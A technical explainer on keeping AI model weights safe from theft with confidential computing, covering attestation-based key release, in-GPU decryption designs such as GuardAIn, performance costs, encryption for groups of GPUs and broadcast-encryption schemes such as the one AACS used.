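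NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a virtual-machine version in which the model owner builds and signs the whole confidential virtual machine (CVM) image. The owner also places the key and its release policy in a key management system on the customer's premises. The operator sets up the hardware and starts the CVM. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, and a GPU in an unapproved state.

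The Kubernetes version uses Trustee, open-source software that divides the work among three services. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide, a broker communicates with the CVM and releases keys, a verifier examines the evidence, and a third service stores the expected measurements. By default, Trustee refuses any request without valid evidence from a protected environment.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, the operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register those expected measurements. But the operator is one of the parties the owner wants protection from. If the operator could register the measurements of a modified CVM without anyone else's approval, the service would treat that CVM as genuine. The owner should therefore control the final policy, or at least have to approve every change. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for the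 virtual-machine version assigns the expected measurements to a separate key-release authority, and states that the design does not protect against a compromised administrator at that authority.

In one implementation described in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the security company Fortanix supplies two services. The first verifies the processor and the GPU and issues the CVM a certificate, and the second holds the model's key and releases it under the approved policy. NVIDIA lists a validated setup in which each server has two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The verifier needs NVIDIA's reference measurements each time it checks a GPU, so a data centre without an internet connection has to store copies beforehand.

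### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, instead published a format for the policy itself in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a file that identifies a model's weights and states the conditions for releasing their key, including the approved measurements and the evidence the hardware must provide. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign the file, so neither can quietly change the agreed conditions.

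The service records which manifest it accepts for each model and ignores any other that a requester supplies. If it checked only the signatures, a thief could obtain the decryption key by submitting a permissive manifest signed with two keys of their own.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, demonstrated the check in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. He made two requests under the same manifest. The service released the key for the first, which contained an approved measurement, but refused the second because its changed measurement wasn't on the list. Both requests used invented evidence and a placeholder key, so the demonstration tested how the service decides whether to release a key, but not the hardware.

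The same limit applies to the 91 checks that OPAQUE published for testing implementations. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the handling of keys while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the checks fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. OPAQUE's own software passes all of them, but Siddique describes this as a self-test, not independent certification.

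The checks use made-up root certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones and do not cryptographically verify the GPU's evidence, so an implementation could pass all 91 checks and still accept a forged GPU report. The checks also cannot show that a real machine erases the key from memory when its permission expires, or that an approved program has no function for exporting the weights.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, the kind of comparison that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. Help Net Security points out that even a correct implementation can't distinguish a chip's own signature from one an attacker made with a key extracted from the chip.

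### Naming individual GPUs

All three designs can restrict a model to approved software on an approved type of GPU. OpenAI's proposal asked for more, namely weights that only particular GPUs can decrypt. With the names NVIDIA uses for its claims, the two policies might look like this in simplified form:

```
Any H100 with approved firmware:
    hwmodel is H100
    and firmware is on the approved list

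Only two particular H100s:
    hwmodel is H100
    and firmware is on the approved list
    and ueid is 5107 or 5139
```

For the extra line to work, the service must read the `ueid` from the signed evidence, because a requester could type any number into an ordinary field. It must also check every GPU attached to the CVM, or an operator could add an unlisted one beside the listed ones. The policy should also name the servers' processors, because the data key goes to the CVM first. AMD's reports, for example, can include an identifier for the individual chip.

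The owner also has to build the list. NVIDIA's certificate doesn't show where a chip is, so somebody the owner trusts must record each GPU's identifier when it is installed and update the list whenever a technician replaces a GPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't specify what the policy must contain. An owner who builds their own key-release service could add a list of devices, but the paper's policies concern whether the right program is requesting the key, and the paper doesn't give a rule for individual chips.

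NVIDIA's designs come closer because their verifier already checks the GPU's evidence. But NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the items in a key release as the secret's identity, the requester's identity, the allowed measurements, the release channel and the audit fields. None of these is specifically a GPU's identifier. *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist*, which covers the Kubernetes version, likewise lists the model, form and number of the GPUs as details for the operator to record, but not which GPUs they are. Trustee checks the verified evidence against whatever rules its administrator writes, so a rule on `ueid` should be possible if the verifier passes that claim through.

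Siddique describes the Weight Custody Manifest as containing approved measurements and required hardware evidence, but doesn't mention a list of devices. A custodian could program the service to check a separate list, but the builder's signature wouldn't protect that list from changes because it would be outside the manifest.

Even with such a list, the result differs from what OpenAI described. The key-release service keeps other GPUs out by checking each GPU against the list before it releases *K*. The encrypted file itself has no mathematical connection to the listed GPUs, because the same *K* decrypts it anywhere. The list is therefore only as safe as that service, but the owner can add or remove a GPU by changing one line.

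## Where the weights are decrypted and what it costs

Once the data key has reached the server, the weights still have to move from storage into GPU memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways of protecting them during this transfer. In one, a CVM decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, so the main processor and the GPU both need a TEE. In the other, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the rest of the server handles only encrypted data. NVIDIA's published designs use a CVM, while the Huawei prototype described earlier decrypts only in the accelerator.

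### From disk to GPU through a CVM

Nothing outside a CVM can access its memory, and at first that includes the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's workaround. The CVM sets aside some unprotected memory, called a bounce buffer, that the GPU can also access. Anyone who controls the host can read this buffer, so the CVM encrypts the data before putting it there. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the GPU, and decrypts it on arrival.

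The CVM and the GPU use a session key for this step. In the toy example, the weights were 12, 7 and 30 and the data key was 8. If the session key is 5, the CVM subtracts 8 from each stored number to recover the weights, then adds 5 to each weight before sending it. The GPU subtracts 5 to get them back.

| Place | Numbers there | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disk or network storage | 20, 15, 38 | Anyone with the data key |
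| CVM memory | 12, 7, 30 | Privileged software inside the CVM |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | 17, 12, 35 | Anyone with the session key |
| GPU memory | 12, 7, 30 | Programs to which the GPU grants access |

The main processor encrypts the CVM's memory, so host software can't read the weights there. But the CVM contains an operating system, a GPU driver and the program that serves the model. An intruder who takes over a privileged part of that software can copy the weights as they pass through.

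The CVM can process the model one tensor at a time and overwrite each readable copy before starting on the next, which limits what an intruder could find in memory at any moment. This helps much less if the data key is still in memory, because the intruder can take the key and decrypt the stored file elsewhere.

NVIDIA's approach also requires a server CPU that can run CVMs. Nertney and Mandakolathur list two technologies for this, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV. They recommend SEV-SNP, a newer version of SEV, because it also protects the CVM's memory from tampering. NVIDIA's mode for using eight Hopper GPUs together has a similar requirement.

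### Removing the bounce buffer

NVIDIA's August release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list bounce-buffer modes for single Hopper, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a more direct method that combines two industry standards, TDISP and IDE. TDISP lets a CVM accept a GPU as part of its protected environment, so the GPU can reach the CVM's memory without a bounce buffer. IDE encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link. The processor and the GPU must both support the method, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic.

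This saves a copying step, but the weights are still readable in the CVM if the data key is sent there.

An accelerator without its own TEE has weaker options. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching such a chip to a TEE on the main processor, with hardware that stops other software from using the chip. Data then crosses the link between the processor and the chip unencrypted, and they warn that this setup isn't completely secure.

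### Why the host still matters when only the accelerator can decrypt

If the accelerator does all the decryption, the CVM never holds a readable copy of the weights. The accelerator can generate the key itself, or a key-release service can send the key only to an accelerator that has passed attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that programs on the host then don't need a TEE, because they handle only encrypted data.

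The Ascend-CC design that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024 works this way, mainly to reduce how much the model owner has to trust. With a CVM, the owner must also trust a processor and an entire operating system, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processor TEEs through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing.

But the host still decides what the accelerator runs. *GUARDAIN*, a fuller account of the same design by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a program that multiplies two tables of numbers. The host sends the accelerator three tasks: copy the tables in, multiply them, and copy the result out. Each task includes the memory addresses of a small program and the data it should use.

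A malicious operator could get the weights even if the accelerator keeps its key secret. They could add a task that copies the weights into the result, or tell the accelerator to put the result at the address where the weights already are and then ask for the contents of that address. They could also wait until the accelerator has decrypted the weights and read its memory directly, perhaps with a debugging command.

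### Taking memory away from the host

GuardAIn's first defence is to control who can use each part of the accelerator's memory, and when. Every request from the host passes through a hardware unit that checks the address. The accelerator can therefore shut the host out by deleting entries from that unit's list of permitted addresses. A model runs as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted input into the accelerator's memory.
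2. The host sends the command to run the model.
3. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the input and any intermediate results.
4. The accelerator checks the tasks and their programs.
5. It decrypts the weights and the input, and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the answer with a key it shares with the user, and only then lets the host collect it.
7. It overwrites the old input with zeros and lets the host supply the next one. The model stays locked until the session ends.

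The decryption program can't start until the accelerator's memory manager has confirmed that the host no longer has access. If the host interrupts the process, the confirmation doesn't arrive and the weights stay encrypted. The memory manager also does not place a result at an address already in use, and the firmware blocks debugging commands.

### Checking each task

Locking the memory wouldn't stop an extra task that the host had queued beforehand, so GuardAIn checks the list of tasks with message authentication codes (MACs), keyed tags like those AES-GCM adds to each piece of the weights.

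Suppose a model uses three programs, *B*₁, *B*₂ and *B*₃, and the host loads them at addresses 10, 20 and 30. The owner and the accelerator share a key, *K*ₘ, and the user and the accelerator share another, *K*ᵤ. In simplified form, the owner and the user produce these tags:

owner's tag = MAC(*K*ₘ; *B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃)

address tag = MAC(*K*ᵤ; 10, 20, 30)

program tag = MAC(*K*ᵤ; owner's tag)

The owner computes the first tag in advance and gives it to the user. The user's software computes the other two after the host reports the addresses. When the command to run arrives, the accelerator recomputes the address tag from the addresses in its own task queue. If the operator has added a copying program at address 40, the accelerator's list is 10, 20, 30, 40, so the new tag differs from the original and the accelerator stops.

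An operator could instead leave the addresses alone and replace the program at address 20. The accelerator detects this when it decrypts the programs and recomputes their tags. A user working with the operator could approve the longer list of addresses, but couldn't make the owner's tag for a changed set of programs without *K*ₘ.

The tags cover the programs and their addresses, but not the addresses of the data each program reads. For those, the design relies on its memory rules. Dhar and colleagues also do not address side channels or bugs in the owner's own programs, so an approved program that accidentally copied weights into its output would pass every check. The operator can also see the model's general structure, although the owner can replace the layer names with random text.

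GuardAIn protects one model on one chip, so the model has to fit in that chip's memory, which is 32 GB on the Ascend 910A. A model with 70 billion weights doesn't fit, even at 8 bits per weight. Splitting it across chips would require fast encryption between them, which the researchers left for later work.

NVIDIA guards against malicious tasks by putting the software that controls the GPU inside the CVM. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that information about the GPU's programs, as well as the data, crosses the link to the GPU in encrypted form. The CVM therefore both decrypts the weights and controls what the GPU runs. A GPU that decrypted its own weights would take over only the decryption, so the owner would still need a trustworthy CVM, or checks like Huawei's, to stop someone from copying the weights out.

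### Does Corvex keep the weights out of the CVM?

Corvex claimed in a March 2026 press release that readable weights never enter "system RAM", but this fits poorly with other details in the release. According to the release, Intel TDX isolates the processor on each server, and the model's builder checks the host's hardware and software before releasing any key. The product therefore appears to include a CVM.

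Both statements could be true. A GPU can run a decryption program like any other program, so the CVM could pass along weights it can't read. The CVM would still control the GPU, which would explain why Corvex needs TDX. In that case the product keeps the weights out of the CVM's memory, but the owner still has to trust the CVM. An intruder who took over the CVM could run a second program on the GPU to copy out the weights, or the private key that Corvex says stays in GPU memory.

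"System RAM" may also mean only memory that the host can read. The CVM could then decrypt the weights in the usual way, and the claim would describe a CVM's normal protection. The wording allows this reading because Corvex compares its product with standard virtual machines that send readable weights to the GPU, and NVIDIA's bounce buffers already prevent that.

To find out which description is right, an owner would need to inspect the program that receives the data key and check that the attestation covers it. Either way, the weights should be safe from ordinary host software if the TEEs work as intended. The difference matters to an owner worried about a flaw in the CVM's own software.

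### Readable weights in GPU memory

The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory for as long as the model is loaded, no matter how they got there. The H100 blocks access to this memory instead of encrypting it, and Jain and colleagues report that Blackwell does the same. A GPU rereads the weights on every pass through the model, and the researchers say that encrypting the memory would slow each read too much.

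Access controls alone give the GPU's memory weaker protection than the CVM's memory, which the main processor also encrypts. They stop host software from reading the weights, but not an attacker who gets around the GPU's firmware or probes the memory itself. Corvex's press release refers to "hardware-encrypted GPU memory" on Hopper and Blackwell, which conflicts with Jain and colleagues' account.

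An attacker who obtained a raw copy of GPU memory could probably interpret it. Jain and colleagues point out that common AI software stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which reveals where each layer begins and ends. Their software, CloakLM, shuffles the layers and scatters them across physical memory, while the program that runs the model can still read them in order. It also shapes PCIe traffic to slow copying. An attacker who controls the operating system could look up the real layout and undo the shuffling. The researchers present CloakLM as a way to make theft harder and as an addition to confidential computing.

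Public descriptions of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are less precise. NVIDIA says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, the connections that carry data between its parts. Neither statement establishes that the GPUs encrypt the contents of their memory. NVIDIA could mean access controls like Blackwell's, and bus encryption protects data only while it is moving. A cautious owner would assume that Rubin's memory also holds readable weights until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

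### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for AI companies that run their models on other companies' servers. "Bare metal" means that the customer's software runs directly on the server instead of in a virtual machine. According to Jiemian News' report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the servers are dedicated to one customer, who manages all of the software on them. Hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect the models and data.

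NVIDIA now offers three arrangements, which differ in whom the model owner has to trust. The table follows the trust boundaries in NVIDIA's documentation, where a "tenant" is the customer using the server.

| Arrangement | Kept out | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | Privileged software on the host | Software in the CVM |
| Confidential containers on Kubernetes | Privileged software on the host | Software in the pod, and the policy that limits it |
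| Confidential Bare Metal | The owner of the infrastructure | The tenant's host software and administrators |

Confidential Bare Metal removes the cloud company from the set of trusted parties, as a CVM also aims to do. But it requires trusting everything the tenant runs on the host and the people who administer the host. A CVM should prevent the host's administrator from reading the weights. On a bare-metal server, that administrator works for the tenant and is trusted under NVIDIA's design.

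This design may suit an AI company whose own staff run its rented servers and want direct control of the hardware. It protects much less against a dishonest employee or a stolen administrator account, which are among the main threats in RAND's higher security levels. It would also be a poor choice for a company that sends its model to a customer's data centre and lets the customer run the host, because the customer, as the tenant, would have access to the software that the design trusts.

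Jiemian News also reports that NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to two Rubin systems with x86 processors, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and the DGX Rubin NVL8. Google Cloud is adding support for Confidential Bare Metal to its A4X Max machines, and Cohere, an AI company, plans to use it in its Model Vault service.

### How much slower the model runs

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing delivers up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system. In more detailed published tests, its engineers ran Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, on a server with B300 GPUs. They compared performance with confidential computing on and off, at 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

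With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the protected system produced between 2.0% and 7.5% fewer tokens per second than normal, with an average loss of 4.9% across the seven settings. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss was between 1.0% and 3.6%, and averaged 2.8%. The advertised 98% of normal speed is within the measured range, but most of the results were lower.

NVIDIA gives two causes for the slowdown. The system has to encrypt the instructions that start each piece of work on the GPU, which adds a delay that matters most when the pieces are small. Encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU are also slower than ordinary ones. Attestation has little effect on speed because it usually happens once, at startup.

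Engineers can reduce the first slowdown by recording a series of GPU operations and replaying them together. NVIDIA's test served the model with a version of SGLang that included recent changes of this kind, so an older version might lose more speed.

The result also depends on the baseline. Both systems ran in virtual machines, so the figures exclude any slowdown from moving from bare metal to a virtual machine. NVIDIA ran the baseline without an SGLang option that speeds up communication between GPUs, so a fully tuned ordinary server might have had a larger lead. NVIDIA says it also measured the wait for the first token, but the published table omits it. Longer prompts and slower transfers could both affect that wait.

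There is less independent evidence. Jain and colleagues put the extra delay from confidential computing at roughly 10–20%, but they take the figure from earlier work and use it to argue for their own alternative. It doesn't directly contradict NVIDIA's main figure, which measures total output rather than delay.

For GuardAIn, Dhar and colleagues measured how much longer the Ascend 910A took to answer one request at a time:

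| Model | Input length | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 100 tokens | 13.74% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B | About 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |

Longer inputs give the accelerator more data to decrypt, but the work of running the model grows faster, so encryption becomes a smaller share of the total. Its share also shrinks with larger models. The Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, generally lost less than 0.1%. These numbers look much better than NVIDIA's, but they come from the system's designers and cover a single chip with no encrypted traffic to other accelerators.

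### How long the weights take to load

Encryption has a separate cost when the server loads the model. If the server can read, decrypt and transfer different pieces at the same time, the slowest step sets the pace:

loading time ≈ file size ÷ speed of the slowest step

Dhar and colleagues measured decryption on the Ascend 910A at 6.1 GB per second when the chip processed data in 1 KB pieces, which fit in a small, fast memory that its processor cores share. With larger pieces, the speed fell to about 1.6 GB per second. NVIDIA's performance tests don't give the speed of encrypted transfers to the GPU.

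A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 16 GB, so decrypting it takes 16 ÷ 6.1 = 2.6 seconds at the higher speed and 10 seconds at the lower. If one processor had to decrypt the whole one-terabyte model from the earlier example, it would take about 2 minutes 44 seconds at the higher speed or 10 minutes 25 seconds at the lower. If 40 accelerators each decrypted a 25 GB share at the same time, they would need only about 4 or 16 seconds, but GuardAIn can't yet split a model this way.

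A CVM design takes more steps because the main processor decrypts the weights with the data key and, if it uses a bounce buffer, encrypts them again with the session key before the GPU decrypts them. Fast GPU decryption doesn't help much if the main processor can't supply the data quickly enough.

Locking memory can also be slow. GuardAIn normally removes the host's access in blocks of 4 KB, and a model with 7 billion weights fills more than three million of them. Removing access to all of them took about 7 seconds. With blocks of 1 GB, each removal took about 15 microseconds, so the same model would need well under a millisecond.

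These delays occur each time an operator loads a model, not each time somebody sends a prompt. A ten-minute start matters little for a server that runs the same model for weeks. It matters more when an operator starts extra servers to meet rising demand, because users have to wait or go elsewhere until the new servers are ready.

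## Encrypting for a group of GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs at once, and the company that serves it may want to load it on any of thousands of servers. The owner therefore has to encrypt the weights for a group of GPUs and be able to add and remove members.

### Why one GPU is not enough

A B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, has 288 GB of memory, according to *Secure AI*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro. The 397-billion-weight model from NVIDIA's speed tests takes up 397 GB at one byte per weight, so it needs at least two B300s. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example needs at least four, and in practice more, because the GPUs must also hold users' conversations.

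Engineers can give each GPU different layers of the model, so that one GPU finishes its steps and passes the results to the next. They can also cut each table of weights into strips and have all the GPUs work on the same step. Suppose a step multiplies the weights 12, 7 and 30 by the inputs 2, 1 and 3 and adds up the products. One GPU holds 12 and 7 and gets 31. The other holds 30 and gets 90. They exchange these numbers and add them to get 121.

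GPUs make such exchanges many times for every token, so NVIDIA connects them with NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe. The weights stay on their GPUs, but the traffic can still reveal them. Someone who saw the 90 and knew that the input was 3 could calculate that the weight was 30. A real result combines thousands of products, so an eavesdropper would have to collect thousands of results and solve for the weights, and rounding would make that harder. The traffic also contains information about users' prompts.

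### Eight GPUs in one server

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one CVM controls eight GPUs and the four switches that link them. NVIDIA's *trusted computing solutions release notes* rule out any other arrangement, so an operator can't use this mode to protect a group of four GPUs.

In Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that an attacker with physical access could compromise data on those links. It added that equipment to record and decode NVLink traffic may be hard to get because NVLink is proprietary. That might stop a criminal, but the attackers that RAND's SL5 is designed to resist have the money and staff to build it themselves.

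Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Driver support for this feature came after the chips. One user who started a CVM with eight GPUs found that NVLink didn't show up, and was told to wait for a new driver. Someone later replied that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590.

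In March, Corvex (2026) announced that it was running such a system in production on the HGX B200, NVIDIA's eight-GPU platform, with attestation of the main processors and the GPUs. NVIDIA now lists encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and the newer HGX B300. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Kubernetes design also list new support for assigning several B300 GPUs to one protected environment.

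### Seventy-two GPUs in one rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the group to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as a "unified security domain". VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale product with confidential computing across all three.

Cloud companies are still adding this protection for Rubin. In October 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said it intended to offer the protection on systems including the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller platform with eight GPUs. It expected that hardware in the last quarter of the year and planned to start with some bare-metal servers.

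NVIDIA also sells racks as parts of larger installations. It describes a "POD" of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs, enough to fill 16 NVL72 racks. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports that the company also plans larger NVLink groups, with 144 GPUs in one rack or 576 across eight racks. A larger group keeps more traffic on NVLink but exposes more GPUs to attack from a compromised one.

### How an owner checks a whole group

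In Protected PCIe mode, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, because a switch with malicious firmware could copy the unencrypted traffic passing through it. A verifier must therefore check 12 devices as well as the CVM. If any device fails attestation, the key-release service should refuse the whole group, since the failed device would receive part of the model or the traffic.

The verifier should also confirm that the GPUs and switches in the reports are connected to each other. Otherwise, an operator could present reports from 12 uncompromised devices while connecting the GPUs through a different, malicious switch. The optional `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` claim described earlier helps because it identifies the switches a GPU is connected to.

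A Vera Rubin rack has many more parts, including 18 trays of GPUs and main processors and nine trays of NVLink switches, according to The Decoder. NVIDIA says owners can attest the Vera Rubin platform, but its product page doesn't specify whether they receive one report for the rack or a separate report from each device. The owner would have to either trust the component that collects the evidence for a single report or establish that more than a hundred separate reports all come from the same rack.

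### Traffic between racks

NVLink encryption only covers traffic within an NVLink group. If a model is split across two separate groups, its intermediate results travel between them over the data centre's ordinary network, which belongs to the operator. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists network security outside the TEE among the things its Kubernetes design doesn't cover.

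CoreWeave encrypts traffic on its backbone with MACsec, a standard for protecting network links. MACsec normally encrypts each link separately, so each network device decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next link. Used this way, MACsec protects against someone who taps a cable but not against a dishonest operator, because the data is readable inside equipment the operator controls.

To exclude the operator, the protected software at each end has to encrypt the data itself. Two CVMs can check each other's attestations, agree on a session key, and send only encrypted data over the network. This takes processor time and may keep the GPUs from using the fastest route, in which the network card reads GPU memory directly. If the model fits into one NVLink group, the owner avoids this problem for everything except prompts and answers.

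### Three ways to give a group the key

Suppose an owner wants 100,000 GPUs to be able to load a model. The owner encrypts the weights once, with one data key, and can get that key to the GPUs in three straightforward ways.

The owner could wrap the data key separately for every GPU. The wrapped keys take little storage. Even at 400 bytes each, 100,000 of them take up 40 MB, or 0.004% of a one-terabyte model. To add a GPU, the owner wraps one more key. To remove one, the owner leaves it out of the next release, but the GPU can still decrypt any earlier release if the operator kept its wrapped key.

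All the GPUs could instead hold the same group key, so the owner would wrap the data key only once. A new GPU must receive the group key securely before it can join. Removing a GPU is harder because it already has the group key. The owner has to create a new group key, deliver it to the other 99,999 GPUs, and use it for future releases. If the manufacturer had burned the group key into the chips' fuses, nobody could replace it.

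With a key-release service, the owner stores one wrapped key and decides at each launch which GPUs may have it. To add or remove a GPU, the owner makes one change to the policy. A removed GPU can't obtain the key again, but the owner can't take back a key that someone has already copied from that GPU.

| Method | Wrapped keys for 100,000 GPUs | To add a GPU | To remove a GPU | Works without a live service? |
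|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrapped key per GPU | 100,000 | Wrap one more key | Omit it from future releases, under a new data key | Yes |
| Shared group key | 1 | Deliver the group key to it | Replace the group key in all the others | Yes, until the group key changes |
| Key-release service | 1 | Edit the policy | Edit the policy | No |

A data centre without an internet connection can run a key-release service on the premises. Fortanix (2026) advertises its product for such sites and says the service runs on several machines so that a single failure doesn't block key release. That matters after a power cut, when thousands of servers may request the key at once. But when the service is on the premises, the model owner has to protect the release policy from the customer's administrators.

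Separate wrapping and a shared group key both need a chip with a long-term decryption key. NVIDIA's GPUs lack one, which is another reason to use the service with current products.

### Broadcast encryption

Television companies and disc makers faced the offline version of this problem long before AI companies did. They had to send the same film to millions of players but exclude a few whose keys had leaked. A disc player may never connect to a network, so its manufacturer can't send it a new key. The player has to decrypt the film using only the keys it left the factory with and whatever is on the disc.

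*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) gives two methods that need far fewer wrapped keys than one per device. Both arrange the devices as the leaves of a binary tree. With eight devices, the tree joins them into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and those into one group of eight.

In the complete subtree method, every group in the tree has its own key, and so does every single device. Device 3 stores four keys: its own, and those for devices 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. Suppose the owner wants to exclude devices 3 and 6. The owner wraps the data key under the keys for these groups:

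- Devices 1 and 2
- Device 4
- Device 5
- Devices 7 and 8

That takes four wrapped keys instead of six. Devices 3 and 6 have none of the four group keys, so they can't recover the data key even if they combine all the keys they hold.

The subset difference method adds keys for groups that exclude a smaller group within them. The owner now needs only two wrapped keys, one for "devices 1–4 except 3" and one for "devices 5–8 except 6".

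Each device belongs to so many such groups that storing a key for each would take too much memory. Naor and colleagues avoid this by computing the keys from a smaller set of secret values called labels. The group of eight starts with a random label. A one-way function takes the label of a branch and outputs labels for the two branches below it, along with the key that excludes the branch itself.

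Device 3 receives the labels for the three branches beside its own path, which contain devices 5–8, devices 1–2 and device 4. From these it can compute the key for "everyone except 7" or "everyone except 1 and 2". It can't compute the key for "everyone except 3", because that would require a label on its own path, and the function can't be reversed. Device 3 also needs three labels for the smaller groups it belongs to and one key for when nobody is excluded, for a total of seven secrets.

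The overhead for *N* devices, *r* of them revoked, is as follows. Logarithms are base 2, and the example uses *N* = 65,536 and *r* = 16.

| Method | Most wrapped keys needed | In the example | Secrets on each device | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrapped key per device | *N* − *r* | 65,520 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete subtree | *r* log(*N*/*r*) | 192 | log *N* + 1 | 17 |
| Subset difference | 2*r* − 1 | 31 | ½ log² *N* + ½ log *N* + 1 | 137 |

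The 192 is 16 × 12, where 12 is the base-2 logarithm of 65,536 ÷ 16. The 137 is 128 + 8 + 1. In simulations by Naor and colleagues, subset difference needed about 1.25 wrapped keys per revoked device on average, which would be about 20 for the 16 revoked devices here.

These savings mattered a great deal for discs, where space was short. DVD Audio set aside 3 MB for wrapped keys. Naor and colleagues calculated that this was enough to revoke about 10,000 devices with the method then in use, or up to 250,000 with subset difference. For a one-terabyte model, wrapping the key separately for each GPU would be simpler, and the wrapped keys would take up almost no space by comparison. Broadcast encryption becomes useful when the owner has to send frequent key updates to isolated sites over a slow connection, or carry them in by hand.

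Excluding a whole branch of the tree adds no more overhead than excluding a single device. If the branches matched data centres, an owner could cut off a captured site with one revocation. But a manufacturer that fuses the secrets into its chips usually doesn't know where each chip will end up, so the branches would more likely match production batches. The owner can also treat chips that don't exist yet as revoked, which stops a GPU made next year from decrypting this year's model.

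In the basic version, whoever assigns the secrets can decrypt everything. If the chip maker assigned them, it could read the weights of every AI company that used the scheme. Naor and colleagues describe a public-key version that lets an owner encrypt without knowing the devices' secrets. The owner would need a long list of public keys (131,071 in the complete subtree example), and the chip maker would still know the private keys if it had generated them.

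### How AACS used it and lost its keys

*Complete tree subset difference broadcast encryption scheme and its analysis* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, 2012) calls subset difference the most popular broadcast encryption scheme and connects it with AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs. Each AACS disc carries a block of wrapped keys. A licensed player unwraps one of them with its own secrets and uses it to obtain the keys that decrypt the film.

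The mathematics wasn't broken, but some players failed to protect their keys. The licensing body had approved programs that played discs on ordinary computers, as well as sealed disc players. In late 2006 and early 2007, hobbyists found the keys by searching the memory of such programs while a disc was playing. One of the keys they published could unlock every disc released up to that point, because no player had been excluded yet and all the discs were encrypted for the same group.

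The licensing body blocked the affected software from decrypting later discs and required its users to update. This couldn't protect the discs already in shops and homes, and hobbyists soon found new keys.

A GPU in a TEE should be much harder to search than a program on a home computer. But model weights are worth more to a thief than a film, and an AI company, like a film studio, couldn't undo a leak. It could stop the compromised GPU from decrypting its next model but couldn't recover the current one.

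Naor and colleagues also designed a way to trace leaked keys. An investigator tests a pirate player with discs that exclude different sets of devices, and narrows down whose keys it contains by seeing which discs it can still play. This works only if the thief distributes a device that uses stolen keys. Someone who steals weights would more likely decrypt the file once and keep the result, which looks the same whichever GPU it came from.

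### One broken member exposes the whole model

All these methods control which GPUs receive the data key, but every GPU in the group receives the same key. Anyone who extracts it from one GPU can decrypt the entire model.

If each GPU has a chance *p* of being broken, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* GPUs is broken is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each GPU has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being broken (a number chosen only for illustration), the chance that at least one is broken is 0.07% for a rack of 72 GPUs, 9.5% for 10,000 GPUs, and 63% for 100,000. To bring the chance for 100,000 GPUs below 1%, the chance per GPU would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million.

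Real attacks wouldn't be independent. A flaw in the firmware could break every GPU of the same type at once, in which case the group's size hardly matters. An attacker who needs physical access would go to the site with the weakest guards rather than pick a GPU at random. elsiejang1 writes that security is limited by the least secure chip and data centre in use. An owner can therefore gain more by removing one badly protected site than by improving the others.

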